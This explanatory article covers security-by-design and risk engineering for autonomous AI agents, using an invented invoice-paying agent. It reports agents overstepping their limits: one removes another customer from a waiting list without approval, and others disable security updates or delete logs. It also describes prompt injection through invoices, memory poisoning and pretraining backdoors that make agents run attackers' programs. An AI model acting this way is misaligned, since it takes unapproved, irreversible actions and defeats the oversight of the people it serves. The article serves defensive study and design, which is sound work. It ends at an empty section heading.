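# Security by design and risk-aware engineering for large autonomous AI systems

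## What does it mean to build security into an autonomous AI system from the start?

Security by design is the practice of building protection into a system's architecture from the beginning, on the assumption that someone will attack it. The software industry's older habit was to ship a product and fix vulnerabilities as people found them. The principles of security by design go back to the shared computers of the 1970s, and engineers now apply them to autonomous AI systems, or agents, which are large AI models that run in a loop with tools, memory and credentials so that they can act as well as answer questions. An agent that misreads an invoice may send money to the wrong place, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

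The hard part is knowing how well the safeguards work. A company can add many of them to an agent and still not know what the agent will do when an attacker chooses its inputs.

### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes agentic systems as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret and reason about a situation. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary of that guidance, each agent has a language model, an input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and an output stream.

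The following example, invented but ordinary, traces one invoice through a company's accounts-payable agent to show how the parts fit together. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers email, looks up the suppliers in the company's records and proposes payments.

1. An email arrives. An ordinary program extracts the text of the invoice and places it after the instructions that the company wrote, such as which invoices need a second signature.
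2. The program sends all of this text to the model, a neural network that has learned from a very large number of examples how to continue a text. The model's output includes a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool: look up this supplier.
3. The program carries out the lookup with the agent's credentials, meaning the key by which the supplier database recognises the agent.
4. The program adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This is the loop, and it runs until the model produces a finished proposal or the program calls a halt.
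5. The program puts the proposed payment in a queue, with payee, account number and amount. A clerk approves it, or, if the company has chosen to automate that step too, the bank interface pays it.
6. The program saves a note to memory, perhaps that this supplier changed banks in March, and shows it to the model the next time the supplier writes.

The model outputs text and other software acts on it, so the model never accesses the database or the bank directly. Everything except the model is conventional code that engineers can read and restrict, and designers can put a check between the model's output and the resulting action.

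### Fifty years of the idea

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for securing multi-user computers. Three of them matter most for agents. Least privilege means giving a component only the access that its present task needs. The accounts-payable agent needs to read supplier records and add entries to a queue, but it doesn't need to edit suppliers' bank details, so its credentials should not allow that. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule allows it. If somebody forgets to write a rule, a legitimate supplier goes unpaid and complains, which is much better than a security hole that nobody notices. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The system must therefore check every payment, including the fortieth to the same supplier and any that a colleague's script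 submits outside the usual process.

Saltzer and Schroeder also defined a "principal", the entity to which a system grants authorizations and which is therefore accountable for their use. If an AI agent logs in with the finance manager's password, the system treats them as the same principal, and its records cannot show which of the two moved the money.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for people building agents, who need complete mediation, a check on every action, more than most developers do.

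Microsoft turned the principles into a procedure. It says it launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002 and made the Security Development Lifecycle an integral part of its software process in 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process. A security adviser joins the product team while it is still writing requirements. During design, the team identifies its "trusted computing base", the components that must function correctly for the system to be secure, and builds threat models. Programmers then use tools to scan the source code for known kinds of error, test the interfaces with malformed inputs, and review each other's code. A separate team does a final security review before release, and after release the developers study each reported flaw to find its cause. Lipner and Howard assumed that flaws would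 remain, so they wanted software to run with the least necessary privilege from the moment it was installed.

Lipner and Howard's evidence was encouraging but modest. Windows Server 2003, the first Microsoft operating system to go through most of the process, needed fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000 had. Its web server needed one in two years, for a component that was off by default. However, Microsoft was counting its own bulletins before and after the change, with no comparison group, and bulletins cover only the vulnerabilities that someone found. Lipner and Howard called conclusive claims "premature", although their closing pages are less guarded. The results are fair evidence that the process reduces vulnerabilities. Lipner and Howard did not claim that any product was free of them, and they doubted that development practice could ever achieve that.

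Governments began promoting security by design later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened its campaign in April 2023 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) calls a product secure by design if its makers built it to protect reasonably against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. It asks manufacturers to assess the risks first, include protections in the design, and take over the burden of staying secure from their customers. By October, 17 partners had joined CISA in an expanded edition, according to its *Secure-by-Design* (2023). More than 200 software makers have since signed CISA's pledge to take specific, measurable steps.

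The pledge has not done much so far. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that CISA's review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 traced 41.5 percent of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities to types of flaw that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types would have counted as "unforgivable" by a standard from 2007. CISA blames organisational culture. Help Net Security points out that the review does not explain why years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered, and that replacing old code can take years and cost a lot. Agents are therefore being introduced by an industry that still has trouble with flaws it has understood for two decades.

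### Risk, stress and assurance

No company can protect everything equally well, so risk-aware engineering means choosing and sizing safeguards by an explicit estimate of what can go wrong, how easily, and how much harm it would do. Threat modelling, which Microsoft's security team ranked as the most valuable part of its lifecycle, is an early form of this. Engineers list the assets, the interfaces through which someone could reach them, the possible harms and how likely each one is. The accounts-payable agent's safeguards should cover payments first, because a payment to a criminal's account loses the whole sum, while an invoice in the wrong folder takes a clerk ten minutes to fix.

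An estimate of how often a system will fail depends on the kind of stress the designer has in mind. Ordinary operational stress arises without malice, from things like blurred scans, the rush at the end of the month or a supplier database that is down. Adversarial stress occurs when someone deliberately chooses inputs or conditions to make the system fail. Suppose an agent that processes invoices picks the wrong bank account for one invoice in ten thousand. A company that handles a thousand invoices a month would expect this about once in ten months, and might reasonably accept it. But an attacker who discovers which invoice triggers the error can send that invoice every day, so the average error rate on ordinary invoices no longer predicts how often the agent will fail.

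Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It is distinct from the safeguard itself, just as a locksmith's test report is distinct from the lock. People offer very different things as assurance. A mathematical proof deserves more trust than a measurement, a measurement by outsiders deserves more than a developer's report on its own product, and a bare assertion deserves hardly any.

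### Why language models strain the older approach

CISA's 2023 guidance recommends parameterized queries, which are an example of a good structural fix. Databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a program inserts a customer's text directly into a command, a malicious customer can type something that the database will execute. With a parameterized query, the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately. The database treats that text as a value for the blank, whatever it contains. Used consistently, parameterized queries remove this vulnerability even in places where nobody had noticed it.

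A language model does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data the way a database does for query parameters. The company's instructions, the supplier's invoice, the database results and the notes from memory all reach the model as one sequence of text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they place text in data that the model reads and the model takes it as an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain a sentence telling the agent where to send the money. Developers label the different sources of text and train models to give the company's instructions priority. The model may then have a strong tendency to follow those instructions over others, but nothing in it enforces that priority.

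Microsoft (2026) gave much the same reason for extending its lifecycle to AI. AI systems collapse the clear trust boundaries of conventional software. Unsafe input can come in through prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, model updates, stored memory and outside interfaces. Memory is a problem for the accounts-payable agent because a false note about a supplier's bank remains there after the email that introduced it is gone.

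Even if instructions and data came in separately, a model's behaviour would still be hard to inspect and correct because it is learned. If a conventional payment program lacks a check, a reviewer can point to the relevant line and a programmer can correct it. The corresponding behaviour in a model depends on billions of numerical values adjusted during training, none of which is a written instruction to ignore requests inside invoices. Code scanners and code reviews, on which the 2005 lifecycle relies heavily, have no source code to examine for this behaviour. Retraining may make a bad response rarer, but it gives no direct way to confirm that the whole class of bad responses has gone. The output can also vary from run to run, so handling an invoice properly once is weak evidence that the agent will do so again.

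Microsoft has added six areas to its lifecycle in response: threat modelling for AI, observability (being able to see what the system is doing), protection of memory, identity and access control for agents, a process for publishing models, and shutdown mechanisms. These areas are sensible, but the announcement included no measurements of how well the additions work.

An important design decision is whether the model belongs to the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If only the model's judgement prevents payment of a fraudulent invoice, the model is part of the trusted base, and security depends on its unpredictable behaviour. The designer can reduce that dependence, without making the model more reliable, by adding a small separate program that compares the account number of every proposed payment with the company's supplier register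 and refuses any mismatch. An attacker can then fool the model completely and still fail to get money into an account outside the register.

### The form of a guarantee

A provable guarantee about any such system has the same form:

> For every input in set X, under assumptions A, property P holds.

For the accounts-payable agent with its separate checking program, X could be every possible email, including malicious ones. P could be that no payment goes to an account outside the supplier register. A would then include the assumptions that the checker's code works as intended, that every payment has to go through it, that the register is correct and that nobody has stolen the bank credentials. An engineer might well prove this, because the proof is about a short conventional program and doesn't depend on what the model does.

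The property also guarantees less than the finance department wants. The agent could still pay a registered supplier twice, or pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived. A guarantee that the agent never pays a fraudulent invoice would be better, but nobody can prove it in this form, because whether an invoice is fraudulent depends on facts outside its text, such as whether the goods reached the warehouse.

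Each letter can also hide a weakness in the guarantee. If X contains only the thousand invoices that the company tried, the guarantee is only a test result. If A includes the assumption that the model disregards instructions in invoices, the proof rules out prompt injection by assumption. P can be true but useless, for instance if it states only that every proposal has an amount in the amount field. Anyone who hears that an agent comes with guarantees should ask what X, A and P are.

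### One statement of the whole ambition

Krti Tallam's short preprint (a paper circulated before peer review), *Engineering Risk-Aware, Security-by-Design Frameworks for Assurance of Large-Scale Autonomous AI Models* (2025), proposes a single pipeline that combines these ideas for large autonomous models. The pipeline starts with a risk assessment at design time, before training begins. Secure training then limits what the model can leak about its data and exposes the model to hostile inputs while it learns. Once in use, the model is continuously monitored for anomalies, and automated audit logs record what happened. Tallam supplements the pipeline with standardized risk metrics, layered controls with human review of high-risk decisions, gated releases, regular attack exercises and cooperation between engineers and regulators.

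According to the abstract, the pipeline delivers "provable guarantees of model behavior under adversarial and operational stress", but the paper contains no theorem, proof or original experiment. It never specifies what property would be guaranteed, for which inputs and under what assumptions. It recommends that organisations apply formal verification, the use of mathematical tools to prove things about a system, to critical decisions. The case studies on defence, open-source models and industry draw on other people's work. The main evidence for security by design is a reported cut in successful attacks of over 60 percent, with 90 percent of baseline accuracy retained. Tallam cites two works for this figure, one of them an earlier preprint by Tallam. Even taken at face value, the figure is a measurement rather than a guarantee, and more than a third of the formerly successful attacks could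 still succeed.

Much of the pipeline is still good practice, and close to what Microsoft and CISA had already recommended for ordinary software. An organisation that followed it would probably build a safer agent than one that did not. But Tallam's list of threats leaves out prompt injection, the attack most likely to affect an accounts-payable agent. The list covers only perturbed inputs, poisoned training data and attempts to extract the model or its data, so the organisation would need other guidance on prompt injection.

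## How are the risks found and ranked before the system is built?

Engineers usually look for risks through threat modelling, in which they go through a design on paper and ask what an attacker could do at each point. This is best done before anyone writes code, when removing a risky connection only means changing the diagram. Ranking the risks is harder because it requires estimates of how often things will go wrong, and nobody has good estimates for a system that does not exist yet.

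### A threat model of the accounts-payable agent

The team first lists the assets, meaning the things worth protecting. For the agent that handles invoices, these include the money in the bank account, the suppliers' bank details, the agent's credentials and the record of who approved which payment. The company's ability to pay on time is also an asset, since an attacker can do damage just by stopping payments.

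Next the team draws a diagram of the data flows. It shows the invoice's path from the email through the model to the queue, the clerk and the bank, and the loops through the supplier database and the agent's memory.

The team then marks every place where an outsider's data can enter. The invoice is obvious, but other places are easy to miss. If suppliers can edit their own contact details through a web portal, the supplier database also contains text that outsiders wrote. A note in memory can contain outside data too, because the model wrote it after reading a supplier's email. A safe rule is to distrust anything the model produces after reading untrusted text until something other than the model has checked it. That includes the payment proposal on the clerk's screen and the agent's explanation of why the payment is in order.

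### Matching the drawing to known attacks

A team that relies on its imagination will miss attacks it has never heard of, so it also compares the drawing with published catalogues.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A malicious invoice falls under indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the text and the system's own user is often the victim. The attacker may want to corrupt the system's output, disrupt the system or extract private information. For the accounts-payable agent, a team thinking only about theft would cover an invoice that changes the payee, but miss one that could block supplier lookups so that payments stall, or one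 that could get the agent to disclose other suppliers' bank details.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open community of security specialists, listed the ten main risks to agentic applications with input from more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos (2026) gives an example of each in *Agentic Security*. In one example, an AI assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A false entry in the assistant's memory has influenced that verification, and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment.

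MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a more detailed knowledge base of attackers' techniques against AI systems. MITRE has added techniques specific to agents, such as taking credentials from an agent's configuration (*Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase has contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones.

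Mapping attacks in detail helps a team decide where to put its effort. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A safeguard at a chokepoint can block several attacks at once.

Part of the resulting threat model might look like this:

| Point in the design | What could go wrong | Catalogue entry |
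|---|---|---|
| Invoice text | The agent adopts the attacker's goal and changes the payee | NIST: indirect prompt injection; OWASP: agent goal hijack |
| Memory | A false note about a bank change affects later payments | OWASP: memory and context poisoning |
| Agent's credentials | Someone uses the agent's access to do what they could not do themselves | OWASP: identity and privilege abuse |
| Outgoing messages | The agent sends supplier data out in an ordinary-looking email | ATLAS: exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation |
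| Text extractor from another company | A tampered update changes what the agent reads | OWASP: agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Clerk's screen | The clerk trusts a confident but false explanation | OWASP: human-agent trust exploitation |

The catalogues have gaps. The NIST taxonomy excludes failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, so a team working only from it would miss the blurred scan. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language-model applications may not fully cover attacks unique to agents. OWASP's newer list and the additions to ATLAS partly close this gap. The company still can't learn from any catalogue how often anyone will try a given attack on it.

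### The joint government guidance on agents

Six agencies from five countries give the same warning in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in spring 2026. They sort the risks of agents into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In one scenario, a company has an agent manage procurement and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses gains the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. The logs look normal because every action is recorded under the agent's name.

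Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. For example, a company adds another firm's scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the old permission decisions. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach billing and refunds.

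Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, with or without an attacker. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Even without malice, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. This is specification gaming, where a system meets the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a real incident of this kind in August. An agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user had not approved that step, and the agent could not undo it.

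Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, and they can cause failures that no single bug explains. Suppose agents that plan, retrieve information and carry out tasks keep passing unclear subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some start producing false results, which others accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious tool, and harmful instructions spread to the rest.

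Accountability risks make it hard to find out what happened. For example, several agents might share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong. Because each agent did a small part and the logs are fragmented, nobody can establish which component or design choice caused the error.

The classes overlap a good deal. The procurement agent's main problem is excessive access, but the compromised tool is also a structural risk and the misleading logs are an accountability risk. This overlap does little harm in a checklist. The agencies attach no probabilities to the classes, though, so a company can use them to find risks but not to rank them.

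The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to expand their role step by step. They also suggest asking whether an agent is the right solution at all, since simplifying or dropping a repetitive process may carry less risk. By the agencies' own account, current practice already goes well beyond this advice, with agents increasingly supporting critical work in infrastructure and defence.

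Taken literally, the advice rules out an agent that pays invoices on its own. It might allow an agent that only reads invoices and drafts proposals, if someone else releases the money. A company can therefore often follow the advice by splitting a job and keeping the dangerous part away from the agent.

The agencies say that until standards and testing methods mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A team's threat model therefore has to cover what happens when an agent follows instructions in an invoice, and the team can't close that item by writing that the agent will ignore them.

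### Ranking by score

The team now has a long list of risks and a limited budget, so it has to set priorities. A traditional way to do this is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways each component can fail (its failure modes) and work out the effects of each failure. They then score every failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen), and detection (how hard it would be to notice in time, with 10 the hardest). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number.

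Suppose the team scores two failures of the accounts-payable agent:

- The agent puts a criminal's account number into a payment: 9 × 2 × 5 = 90.
- The agent files an invoice in the wrong folder: 3 × 6 × 5 = 90.

The method is wrong to rank these two risks as equal, because one could cost the company tens of thousands of dollars and the other takes up ten minutes of a clerk's time.

Multiplying the scores can mislead because they are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times worse, and the financial loss may be thousands of times larger. Multiplication treats the ranks as quantities, so here the higher severity score and the lower occurrence score cancel exactly. The product also responds unevenly to one-point changes. Raising the occurrence of the fraudulent payment from 2 to 3 adds 45 points, but raising its severity from 9 to the maximum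 of 10 adds only 10.

A team can still use FMEA to list failures systematically, which is its useful part, without multiplying the scores. It can sort the failures by severity first and address every one above a certain level, whatever its other scores. The agencies recommend rating an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is a useful addition for payments because a clerk can delete a queued proposal but may never recover money that has left the bank.

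Occurrence is a weak score for attacks, because a guess based on honest invoices is a poor guide to how often a failure will happen when somebody is trying to cause it.

### Looking at the whole system

FMEA examines a system component by component, so it can miss accidents in which every component works as its designer intended. The agencies consider component-level analysis insufficient for agents because the risks often come from interactions. They recommend system-theoretic approaches, particularly System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec.

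In STPA, analysts describe a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a person, a program or an AI model. The analysis of the accounts-payable agent would go roughly as follows.

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. One such condition is an approved payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier.
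2. It draws who controls what. The agent controls what enters the queue, and the clerk controls what leaves it. The clerk's feedback is the information on the screen.
3. For each command, it asks when the command would be unsafe: if someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops or continues it for the wrong length of time. "Approve" is unsafe if the account number has changed and nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier.
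4. It asks how that could come about. In this design, the clerk learns about the change only from the agent's summary. The agent wrote the summary from a note in memory, and the note came from the attacker's email.

The team has now found much the same fraud as in Sotiropoulos's example by examining the structure of the design. The extractor read the text correctly, the memory stored the note, and the clerk approved a proposal that looked proper. An FMEA might have listed the clerk as a safeguard against the agent's mistakes, even though the clerk sees only what the agent provides. The remedy is to give the clerk another source of information.

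STPA takes skilled people a lot of time, its results depend on how completely they draw the system, and it does not rank the risks it finds. The agencies present no results comparing it with other methods on AI agents, so the case for using it here rests on how well it fits the problem.

### Putting the risks in money

To compare safeguards, a company can estimate the expected loss, which is the average loss if the same conditions continued for a long time:

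> expected monthly loss = hostile emails per month × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the company receives 10 hostile emails a month, 5 percent of them succeed, and each success costs the full payment limit of 40,000 dollars. The expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 40,000, or 20,000 dollars a month. If the company paid for a model that is harder to fool and halved the success rate, the expected loss would fall to 10,000 dollars a month. If it instead lowered the payment limit to 500 dollars, the expected loss would fall to 250 dollars a month.

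| Design | Expected monthly loss at the estimated rate | Monthly loss if all ten emails succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Success rate halved | $10,000 | $400,000 |
| Payment limit of $500 | $250 | $5,000 |

The last column matters because the 5 percent is unreliable. It probably comes from a test with a fixed set of hostile emails, but real attackers drop the emails that fail and send more like the one that worked, so the success rate can climb quickly. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current tests, though useful, may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can find. They add that a test measures a model at one moment, and that new attacks or changes to the model can overturn the result. They were writing about attacks through the user's own prompt, but the reasoning applies equally to emails.

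The payment limit does not depend on the success rate, because ordinary software enforces it. Even if all ten emails succeed, the company loses 5,000 dollars, a quarter of what it originally expected to lose in an average month. Vassilev and colleagues likewise suggest that designers may assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input, because no current defence stops every injection technique.

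The limit has gaps too. It caps each payment but not the number of payments, so a thousand successful emails at 500 dollars each would cost half a million dollars. The company therefore also needs a cap on the monthly total. Both caps hold only if the agent cannot raise them or pay by another route. A clerk also has to handle legitimate invoices above 500 dollars, which costs money, and the attacker could try to deceive the clerk instead of the agent.

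Rough estimates can be enough to make a decision. In this example, the lower limit would leave one fortieth as much loss as halving the success rate, whether the true rate is 1 percent or 50, so the company can choose between them without knowing the rate. It can also calculate the success rate above which a safeguard pays for itself. If the extra clerical work costs 3,000 dollars a month, the lower limit is worth having when each of the ten emails has more than about a 0.8 percent chance of succeeding. The estimate of 5 percent can therefore be inaccurate without changing the decision, as long as the true rate is above that threshold.

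Average losses are a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance each month of losing 20 million dollars also has an expected loss of 20,000 dollars a month, but it could bankrupt a company that would survive frequent small frauds. The calculation does not determine how much of that risk to accept, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends so much on the organisation and the use. The company's managers have to set it themselves, preferably before they approve the design.

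## How are the model, its training data and its release protected?

A company that builds an accounts-payable agent rarely trains the model from scratch. It takes a finished model from a developer, adds software packages that other people maintain, and may train the model further on its past invoices. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages, before a hostile email ever arrives. A payment limit would still cap the loss, but the company also wants to know that nobody has planted anything in the model and that the version it runs is the one the developer meant to release.

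### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents, hoping that a model will learn from them. This can create a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then do what the attacker chose. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss the backdoor.

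Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and the larger ones trained on more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

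At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled output, and the trigger produced increases of more than 200. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

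However, producing gibberish is very different from making a fraudulent payment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the experiment did not involve stealing data and that the models were much smaller than today's strongest models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent.

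Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) each, with 0.1 percent of the text poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which is ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries.

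| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more successful, but an agent in daily use may well encounter the same trigger that often. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the poisoning.

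The attack needed far more than 250 documents. By the paper's figures, 0.1 percent of the text is about half a million documents. With only 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run with the rare trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger with so few. A few hundred documents can break a model's output when a trigger appears, but neither experiment made a model reliably take a harmful action with so few.

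Getting the documents into the training data looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted in website comment sections would get through. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4 percent had comments. In simulation, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters that developers use to clean their data. Multiplying the three figures suggests that planted comments would reach the training data from about 0.13 percent of all pages. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated posting could do.

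The two 2026 papers differ on whether larger models are safer. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, under 15 percent at 709 million parameters compared with about 40 percent at 65 million. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference for one brand over another, and their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. The results may differ because fine-tuning could remove a preference more easily than a rule tied to a trigger. Commercial models are far larger than those tested, so neither result establishes whether size makes them safer.

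Developers can favour trusted sources and filter out suspicious documents, but neither measure is formally guaranteed to work. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents written as ordinary prose worked better than ones that imitated an agent's conversations, so the most effective documents also have the fewest features a filter could recognise. Further training on clean data is also unreliable. It weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but hardly affected the strongest one that Hu and colleagues planted. For the accounts-payable agent, the separate program that checks account numbers is a better protection than screening the data or further training, because it works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

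### Differential privacy

If the company fine-tunes a model on old invoices, the model may memorise a supplier's account number and later reveal it to someone else. Training with differential privacy reduces this risk by placing a provable limit on how much any single record can affect the trained model. The usual method calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change, and adds enough random noise to hide it.

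Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

> P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Suppose a model trained without a certain invoice would have a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the supplier's account number, perhaps by a lucky guess. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, adding the invoice can raise that chance to at most about 0.27 percent, because the multiplier, e^ε, is about 2.72. With ε = 8 the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the formula gives no useful limit in this case. Customers therefore need to know ε to judge a developer's claim of differential privacy.

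Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record. If the same account number appears in 40 invoices, the exponent for all of them together is 40ε. Differential privacy is therefore also a poor defence against poisoning by hundreds of documents. With ε = 1, the multiplier for 250 documents is e^250, a number with 109 digits.

Even a very strong privacy guarantee does not show whether the model acts safely. A model that ignored its training data and approved every invoice would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the best possible values, because changing a training record would not affect it. It would also pay every fraudulent invoice it received. The guarantee also does not cover information that the agent reads while working. If the program puts a supplier's bank details into the model's input, the model can repeat them, no matter how strong the guarantee is for its training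 data.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does aim at behaviour. The developer attacks the model during training and adjusts it to respond better. In symbols, the aim is

> min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x), y) ]

θ is the model's parameters, x is an input such as an invoice, y is the right response, and L is the loss, a score of how wrong the model's response is. A is a set of changes an attacker might make to the input. The inner maximum is over these changes, and picks out the one that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is over the parameters, which are adjusted to make the loss as low as possible even with that change. Training alternates between the two steps many thousands of times.

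If a developer could solve this exactly, the model would do as well as possible against the worst attack in A, on average over the training examples, but that attack could still succeed. In practice, the developer can't solve the inner part exactly because there are too many possible changes to check, so a search program looks for a damaging one and may miss a worse one. Tallam recommends combining adversarial training with differential privacy, cryptographic hashing and gated release, but this does not remove the limit. Mathematical certificates of robustness replace the search with a proof, at least for narrow sets of changes.

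The larger difficulty is choosing A. For images, researchers often use all changes that alter each pixel by less than some small amount. Nobody has a comparable description of every hostile sentence that could appear in an invoice. A developer might train on a thousand known tricks for changing a payee, and the model may also learn to resist close variations of them. But training with this formula doesn't optimize for resistance to anything outside A, and an attacker who studies the finished model can search for attacks that were left out. A backdoor is an extreme case, since the developer would have to guess the trigger to include it in A.

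### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

The developer has to deliver the finished model intact. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature on the hash links the file to whoever holds a particular secret key.

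A model usually consists of several large files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, therefore recommends signing a manifest, a list with the hash of every file. The customer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes from the files on disk, and rejects the model if any differ. The customer should do this immediately before loading the model, since someone could alter the files after the download. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software for this purpose that handles models of any size and format.

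Developers can protect the record of their training data with a Merkle tree. A program hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. The developer publishes the root. To prove later that the tree includes a certain record, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a million records need about 20 levels, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes about 640 bytes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, 2021) specifies such proofs for public logs of website certificates.

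The proof shows that the record is the same one the developer put in the tree, but it doesn't detect poisoning. The tree also can't show that the developer trained on these records and no others. It is most useful after someone discovers that a document is poisoned, when an investigator wants to know whether that document was in the collection.

Signatures have the same limit. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can attach a signed statement, such as a claim that the model reached a certain test score. The customer then knows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it, but still has to decide whether to believe it.

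### A compromised package and the gate it went around

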